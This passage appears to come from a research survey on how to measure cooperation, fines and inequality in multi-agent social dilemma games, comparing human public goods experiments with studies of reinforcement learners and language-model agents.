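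Wei and colleagues also measure how evenly agents share the cleaning, by putting each agent's number of cleaning steps into their equality formula in place of its return. In the harder game, two agents trained with their method cleaned 0.30 times per step between them and earned 0.31 points per step. Two agents that each received the group's average reward cleaned almost as often, 0.28 times per step, but earned only 0.18 points. The evenness of the work was 0.74 in the first case and zero in the second, where one agent did all the cleaning. The total amount of cleaning would not have revealed this difference, and the return would have indicated a problem without identifying it.

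Harvest requires agents to hold back, and the number of apples eaten per episode shows whether this restraint benefits the group. Researchers can measure restraint by recording how often agents fail to show it by picking apples in sparse areas, which Demir and colleagues treat as defection. In Allelopathic Harvest, the corresponding measure is the share of berry sites with the most common colour. It shows how far the group has settled on one crop, but not which agents planted it.

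Such measures can also distinguish between opposite failures that produce the same return. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* calls this problem feedback aliasing. In its version of Cleanup, an agent loses a point for each cleaning shot, so the return is highest with a moderate number of cleaners, and a group with too few can get the same return as a group with too many. Sustainability is low when there are too few cleaners, because the apples stop growing, and equality is low when there are too many, because the cleaners lose points while others eat.

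In the experiment, language models wrote programs to control the agents and then revised them using either the average reward alone or the average reward and the four measures. Adding the measures raised efficiency in Cleanup from 1.79 to 2.75 with one model and from 1.14 to 1.37 with another. It made little difference in Gathering, where the return is less ambiguous. Each condition had only three runs, and the conditions' ranges overlapped in Cleanup, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

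### Gross and net return

With a fee of 1 and a fine of 50, two groups can have the same return after very different episodes:

| | Group without punishment | Group with four hits |
|---|---|---|
| Apples eaten (gross return) | 100 | 304 |
| Fees | 0 | 4 |
| Fines | 0 | 200 |
| Collective return (net) | 100 | 100 |

The punishing group earns three times as much from its apples, but loses the entire gain to punishment. If the fines deter overharvesting, hits will become rare and the net return will rise towards 304; otherwise, the group will keep losing 51 points with every hit. The gross return measures how well the group uses its resource, and the net return measures what its members end up with. Neither return alone shows the loss from punishment, which is the difference between them.

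The gross and net totals can be equal even when sanctions transfer many points between agents. In Yaman and colleagues' role game, for example, the punisher receives whatever the target loses, so sanctions change only the individual returns. A study should therefore list fees, fines and payments separately for each agent.

It should also state which rewards enter each measure. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes efficiency to its language models as the rate at which the group collects apples, but its formula adds up returns, which are reduced by the points lost to cleaning and punishing. Some of its groups have negative efficiencies, which would be impossible for a rate of collecting apples. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), whose experiments modify the agents' rewards, avoids this confusion by stating that all four measures use the environment's original rewards.

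### Equality when returns are negative

Fines can also make the equality measure meaningless. For two agents with returns of 10 and −20, the gaps add up to 60 (30 in each direction) and the total return is −10, so

$$\text{Equality}=1-\frac{60}{2\times 2\times(-10)}=1+1.5=2.5$$

on a scale that should end at 1. With returns of 20 and −10, the gap is the same but the total is positive, and equality is −0.5. When the returns add up to zero, the measure is undefined, and close to zero it takes extreme values.

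Negative equality values occur in practice. In the Cleanup results of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, where agents lose points for both cleaning and punishing, two conditions have average equalities of −1.75 and −3.06, and the lowest single value is −15.9. A value that extreme can dominate an average over several runs. Such values are especially likely early in training, because untrained agents fire at random. Wei and colleagues report that all their methods began with negative returns in Cleanup for this reason.

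A value within the proper range can also mislead. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) describes a group in Cleanup where every agent cleaned and none ate apples. The group's equality was 1.00, the maximum, but its efficiency was −2.87, which means the ten agents lost an average of 287 points each.

One remedy is to calculate equality from income before fees and fines. In Harvest and in Hughes and colleagues' version of Cleanup, this income is the number of apples each agent ate, which is never negative. But this measure leaves out the effect of punishment on inequality. If five agents each eat 60 apples and one of them receives two fines, equality before fines is 1. Ignoring the small fees, the returns after the fines are 60, 60, 60, 60 and −40, and equality is 0.6. A study that reports only the figure before fines should also report how the fines were distributed.

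The average gap between two agents' returns, in points, can be used with negative returns because it involves no division by the total. So can the return of the worst-off agent, which Gallego reports. In that study, an AI system repeatedly redesigned the process by which a language model writes programs for Cleanup. When the system aimed for the highest total return, the programs written by one model reached an efficiency of 3.20 and an equality of 0.55. When it aimed to raise the lowest return, efficiency was 3.16, equality was 0.98, and the worst-off agent earned 290 points. Efficiency alone would barely have distinguished the two results. However, the same program controlled all the agents, so the experiment does not show that self-interested agents would agree to take turns cleaning.

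Comparing returns is also questionable when agents get different rewards for the same outcome. If two agents each eat 100 apples, but an apple is worth 0.5 points to one and 1.5 to the other, their returns are 50 and 150 and their equality is 0.75, even though they harvested the same amount. Demir and colleagues object to using such raw differences as a training signal. In their Harvest experiment, a penalty for falling behind made the agents with low rewards stop moving. They propose rescaling each agent's recent reward relative to its own lowest and highest values before comparing it with other agents' rewards.

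### Inequity aversion in Harvest and Cleanup

The penalty that Demir and colleagues tested comes from Hughes and colleagues, whose study also gives the clearest example of a gap between gross and net return. They adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Besides the dislike of earning less than others that leads agents to fine (disadvantageous inequity aversion), it includes a dislike of earning more (advantageous inequity aversion). Agent *i* learns from the internal reward

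$$u^t_i=r^t_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e^t_j-e^t_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e^t_i-e^t_j,0)$$

where α sets the strength of the disadvantageous form and β that of the advantageous form. The comparison uses a running total of recent rewards,

$$e^t_i=\gamma\lambda e^{t-1}_i+r^t_i$$

because agents seldom eat on the same step, and comparing single steps would make whichever agent had just eaten look rich. The discount factor γ and a further setting λ determine how quickly old rewards fade. If their product were 0.95, an apple would still count for about 0.6 after ten steps. (The original paper prints a wrong index in the last term of the first formula; Demir and colleagues give it correctly.) The best results came with a β of only 0.05, against 5 for α.

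An agent with only the α term can reduce its penalty by fining whoever is ahead of it. An agent with only the β term is penalised for being ahead, and can reduce its lead by cleaning or by leaving apples to others. Hughes and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in groups of five and compared them with ordinary agents, which failed to cooperate in either game.

| | Dislike of earning more (β) | Dislike of earning less (α) |
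|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | High return when all five agents had it; two of them did most of the cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five had it | Much larger improvement, even when only one of the five had it |

The β term gives an agent a clear signal in Cleanup, because cleaning produces apples for others and quickly reduces the agent's lead over them. The signal is noisier in Harvest, where an agent's lead depends on where apples happen to be growing.

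Hughes and colleagues also offer a simple calculation of why a dislike of earning more needs many agents that share it. In the short term, a defector earns *d* and a cooperator *c*, with *d* > *c*. If *x* out of *N* agents cooperate, the average is $d-(d-c)x/N$. A defector that loses *k* points for every point by which it exceeds this average is left with

$$d-k(d-c)\frac{x}{N}$$

which is less than *c* once *x*/*N* is greater than 1/*k*. With *k* = 2, more than half the group must already cooperate. They argue that early learning in Cleanup produces several cooperators, while in Harvest the agents learn to defect first. Fining has the opposite requirement, because there have to be defectors for an agent to learn to police them. The calculation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

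They tested whether the timing of the penalty matters by delaying it. The delay prevented effective policing in Harvest and removed the benefit of the β term in Cleanup, which supports their view that the penalty works as an early warning. For Harvest, they measured the effect by the number of apples eaten. This was a sensible choice because a group that stopped fining could have had a higher return even while it depleted its apples.

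Hughes and colleagues call the Harvest result "grossly inefficient" because of the fines, whereas the groups with the β term in Cleanup had no such losses. The researchers plot equality only for Cleanup. Large fines could have made equality hard to interpret in Harvest.

Wei and colleagues did not find the same benefit. Their inequity-averse agents in Harvest depleted the apples and had an efficiency of 0.43, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents. But Wei and colleagues trained two agents instead of five, used a single random seed and were testing a competing method. They also did not report fines separately, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from punishment.

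### What recent studies report

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 besides *SocialJax* report measures other than return. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* and Caftory and colleagues use all four of Perolat and colleagues' measures. Demir and colleagues report return, sustainability, peace and the number of hits for each type of agent. Studies report fines less often. The main results table in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, for instance, lists efficiency, equality and sustainability but neither peace nor the points lost to punishment, although its Cleanup beam takes 50 points per hit.

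Caftory and colleagues also use the measures as training targets. Their method ranks pairs of episodes by a measure such as peace, trains a network to predict rewards that agree with the rankings, and trains the agents on those rewards. A high score on the chosen measure then shows that the training worked, but isn't independent evidence that the group is doing well. For example, agents trained for peace could score highly by avoiding one another and most of the apples. Researchers should therefore check such a group with measures that were not used in its training.

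The table matches common questions about a group to the measures that answer them.

| Question | Measure | Error if a study reports only return |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the group use its resource? | Apples eaten, before fees and fines | Heavy fines make a good harvest look poor |
| What does punishment cost? | Fees and fines, listed separately | A small harvest and a costly punishment look the same |
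| Does the resource last? | Sustainability and apples left at the end | Early depletion can look like a steady but modest harvest |
| Who contributes? | Waste cleaned by each agent, or apples picked in sparse areas | One overworked cleaner can look like shared work |
| Who benefits? | Equality before fines, and the lowest return after them | One agent's losses disappear in the total |
| How much time do agents spend removed? | Peace, by type of agent | A gain from having fewer harvesters looks like restraint |
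| Whom does the group punish? | Hits per opportunity, by the target's behaviour | Punishment of contributors goes unnoticed |

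## What the same measurements show in human groups and language-model agents

Experimental economists were measuring punishment among people long before learning agents could punish each other with a beam. Their standard design is a public goods game in which players see what the others gave and can then pay to fine them. Players don't have to chase or aim, so every punishment reaches its intended target, and the experimenter knows what that target contributed. Four measures carry over to simulated agents: contributions with and without punishment, punishment received at each level of contribution, retaliation, and earnings after fees and fines.

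### Contributions with and without punishment

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per period, and every token contributed to the pot paid each member 0.4 tokens. Each contribution of one token therefore cost the contributor 0.6 tokens net but raised the group's total earnings by 0.6. After seeing the contributions, each player could assign up to ten punishment points to every other member. Each point reduced the target's earnings for that period by 10%, and the punisher's fee rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. The screen listed the other members in random order, so players could not build reputations or punish one another for earlier periods.

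Every student played ten periods with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group throughout, and others joined a new random group each period. Their average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
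| Fixed groups, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In two extra sessions, no two players met more than once while punishment was available, and people still punished free-riders as heavily as in the other groups whose members changed. A purely selfish player would not have paid to punish, because it could bring no later benefit. Fehr and Gächter think the motive is anger. They gave 33 other people a description of a free-rider among generous contributors, and the median reported anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Simulated agents have no such motive unless researchers build one in, for instance as a pseudoreward.

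Contributions also jumped in the first period after the experimenters introduced punishment, and dropped in the first period after they removed it. Players choose their contributions before anyone can punish, so they must have anticipated the fines. A reinforcement learner without prior training has to be punished before it can learn to avoid punishment, so some of the deterrence that people achieve with a threat requires actual punishments among learning agents.

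### Punishment received at each level of contribution

Fehr and Gächter compared the punishment points a player received with how far that player's contribution fell below the average of the other three. Players received about 0.42 more points for each token of shortfall in fixed groups and 0.24 more in changing groups. Contributing more than the average made no significant difference to the points received.

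By a rough calculation, these slopes were steep enough to deter free-riding in fixed groups, but only just steep enough in changing groups. In fixed groups, players earned about 30 tokens per period before punishment, so each punishment point removed about 3 tokens and each token of shortfall lost a player about 1.3 tokens. That is about twice the 0.6 tokens the player saved by withholding it. In changing groups the loss was about 0.65 tokens, barely more than the saving. Consistent with this, fixed groups approached full contribution while changing groups stayed near 12 tokens. Fehr and Gächter instead argue that players who meet new people every period struggle to settle on a common standard, and both explanations could be true.

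People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools around the world. Groups were fixed for ten periods, and each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target. The pools differed only slightly in how severely they punished free-riders, but very widely in antisocial punishment, which is the punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. In some pools, it was as harsh as the punishment of people who had contributed less.

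Members contributed less in pools with more antisocial punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in the least cooperative pool to 90% in the most cooperative. Because human results vary this much, a simulation that fails to match one pool may still resemble another.

Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher, which can conflict with measures based on the group's average. Suppose four players contribute 10, 12, 20 and 20 tokens, and the one who gave 10 punishes the one who gave 12. By their definition this is antisocial, although the target gave less than the average of 15.5. A regression of punishment received on contribution would treat the same act as punishment of a low contributor. The regression's single slope is negative if low contributors receive more punishment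 and positive if high contributors do, but a slope near zero could mean that people rarely punish, that they punish at random, or that two camps punish each other equally.

Contributing one more token loses a player 0.6 tokens. Each punishment point takes away 3 tokens, so the contribution pays only if it reduces the punishment received by more than 0.2 points. A slope between 0 and −0.2 means that the group punishes low contributors more, but too weakly to make contributing worthwhile.

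### Retaliation and response

In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, players who were fined after contributing less than all their tokens raised their contribution in the next period in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. In changing groups, they did so in 78% of cases, by an average of 3.8 tokens. These figures may overstate the effect of fines because they include no comparison with similar players who were not fined, and someone who has just contributed very little has more room to increase than to decrease.

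The response was much less uniform across Herrmann and colleagues' 16 pools. Low contributors who were fined raised their contributions in 15 of them, but the increase was statistically significant in only 11. The increase per point was smaller where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.87). This may be because free-riders who expect to be fined whatever they do gain less by contributing more, or because people in some pools feel less ashamed when others fine them. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

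Some antisocial punishment seems to be revenge. Players never learned who had fined them, but a free-rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues therefore tested whether people punished more after being fined in the previous period, holding constant what the punisher and the target had contributed. Antisocial punishment rose with the fines received, and the effect was highly significant in seven pools. Holding contributions constant matters because fines received and fines given could be correlated without revenge. For example, members of a group that stays in conflict for several rounds both give and receive many fines.

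### Earnings after fees and fines

In the first period, Fehr and Gächter's groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it. Those with fixed membership were ahead from the fourth period, but those with changing membership needed nine periods to catch up. By the last period, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it, by roughly 20% where membership was fixed and 10% where it changed.

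Contributions alone would have produced gains of about 41% and 30%, so fees and fines still used up at least half of those gains. In an experiment that ended after three periods, punishment would have appeared to harm groups.

### Small language models in the same game

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* repeats Herrmann and colleagues' game with language models. Each player is a copy of a Qwen 2.5 model that reads a description of the game and replies with a number. The models have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so even the largest is small by current standards. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. The paper argues that each model plays at a fixed level instead of adapting. Without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions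 stayed flat or rose.

In the table, the targeting slope is the change in punishment received for each additional token contributed. Retaliation is the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next.

| Parameters | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
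| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Punishment lowered the agents' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised those of humans by about 12 in the study's comparison data. In three of the six models, high contributors clearly received more punishment than low contributors. The study concludes that these agents target conspicuous contributors from the start, without any history of conflict. That fits the results for the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but in the 7-billion model, punishment decreased with contributions in round 1 and increased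 with them only overall.

The largest model punished low contributors. If the study measures punishment in points, its punishment slope of −0.25 is just past the threshold of −0.2, so contributing more slightly raised an agent's payoff on average. The agents still didn't contribute more.

The agents' prompts may explain this. None of the contribution prompts reproduced in the study mentions a punishment stage or fines. If the agents saw nothing else, they could not anticipate being fined and would have seen a fine only as an unexplained drop in earnings. The prompt for the punishment decision lists only the current round's contributions. An agent that doesn't know about earlier fines cannot retaliate for them, so these prompts should produce a correlation near zero whatever the model's tendencies.

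The results also depended on whether the study called the same deduction a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or "punishment". At 14 billion parameters, final contributions ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens depending on the word, a wider gap than any of the changes in the table. At 7 billion parameters, agents that could charge a "fee" contributed 16.03 tokens, slightly more than without punishment. The labels did not rank in the same order across models. A fall of 2 tokens under one wording is therefore weak evidence that punishment itself discourages contributions.

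Finally, the agents answered in free text, and the program reading their replies recorded zero punishment when it could not find a number. Even random failures of this kind would lower the punishment totals and bring the slopes closer to zero. If the program missed 40% of replies at random, a true slope of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. Failures that were more common at certain contribution levels could even reverse a slope's sign. The study describes its totals as lower bounds because of these failures, but says the slopes should be little affected. It describes the targeting result as secondary and in need of replication.

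### Models that choose or write the rules

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a language model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group with sanctions and one without, and then contributed up to 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent 1 token or to take 3 away.

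Copies of Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. Copies of o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose that group 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. The researchers conclude that reasoning models tend to free-ride, but o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting always chose the group with sanctions and always contributed more than 5 tokens. The researchers also ran two of the five reasoning configurations only once. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

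Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people punished 1.66 times for every reward. Llama agents punished only 0.06 times for every reward, but their earnings suggest that these punishments were not negligible. They contributed 5 tokens more per round than GPT-4o agents but earned 1.2 tokens less. Their contributions should have given them about 51 tokens per round, but they earned 47. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total, so about one such token per agent per round would account for the gap. The ratio is still low because the agents also gave many rewards.

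Another experiment, in *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), tested whether language models would introduce punishment themselves. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B could propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. None of 30 deliberations produced a rule that agents should spend tokens to punish one another. An automated search for good rules did produce one, under which agents were to spend a token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum.

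However, only ten of the 30 deliberations took place in a public goods game. The others concerned a grid world and a trading market, where there was less reason to propose such a rule. One of the agents' rules also imposed a 5% penalty on low contributions, so they were not opposed to all sanctions. The researchers suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules to punish its own members. Another possible reason is that an overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent that paid to punish increased its own risk of elimination.

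In the public goods game, groups under the evolved rules scored 0.47 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, against 0.38 for groups that wrote their own. Punishment may have contributed little to this, because the evolved rules also required everyone to contribute all 10 tokens, and there was no one to punish if agents obeyed. When the researchers changed the game so that contributions destroyed value, agents kept enforcing a norm that now harmed them, and the same rules scored lowest, at 0.48 against 0.54 for deliberation.

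### A manager with the power to punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, although today's leading models are newer still. One of five agents served as manager and could fine or reward the others. Groups of Grok 3 agents cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% with one, which the researchers describe as enforcement rescuing a defector.

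But the agents with a manager could also talk to each other. Communication without a manager had already raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%, so the manager can account for very little of the increase. The two starting figures, 16% and 4.5%, appear to come from the same condition, as do 96% and 55.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so results for a single condition can vary a great deal between sets of runs. Any contribution counts as cooperation here, so Claude scored 100% on its own while contributing only half its tokens.

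Groups that mixed different models offer a cleaner comparison, because their members could communicate whether or not there was a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen Plus, the model most prone to defect, and by only 0.5 points in the mix without it. This is better evidence that enforcement matters among language models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, because the manager could also give rewards and had to stand for election.

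### Reading about punishment and learning from it

Unlike reinforcement learners, these language models do not update their weights during play, so a fine can affect an agent's next decision only through the text in its prompt. If a language model ignores fines for ten rounds, that is weak evidence that a learning agent would ignore them over thousands of episodes. A language model that contributes when punishment is possible may be drawing on descriptions of human behaviour in its training data, so its cooperation does not show that it learned from fines.

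The closest human counterpart is the jump in contributions as soon as punishment becomes possible. Researchers could look for the same jump in language-model agents by telling only some of them about the punishment stage before their first contribution. To measure the reaction to actual fines, they could give agents identical earnings but tell only some of them that part of the loss was a fine for contributing too little. There is reason to expect agents to react to explicit information, because when the prompts in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* stated what the others would contribute, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, similar to the 0.5 to 0.7 found in people.

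Group composition also limits the comparison. Fehr and Gächter explain their results by a mixture of selfish people, people willing to cooperate if others do, and people willing to pay to punish. A group of identical agents may contain no punishers, or no agents that need punishing. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiments, groups made up only of Qwen Plus agents contributed nothing when they had neither communication nor a manager. When four Claude agents joined a single Qwen agent and all could communicate, the group cooperated 99.5% of the time without a manager to punish its members.
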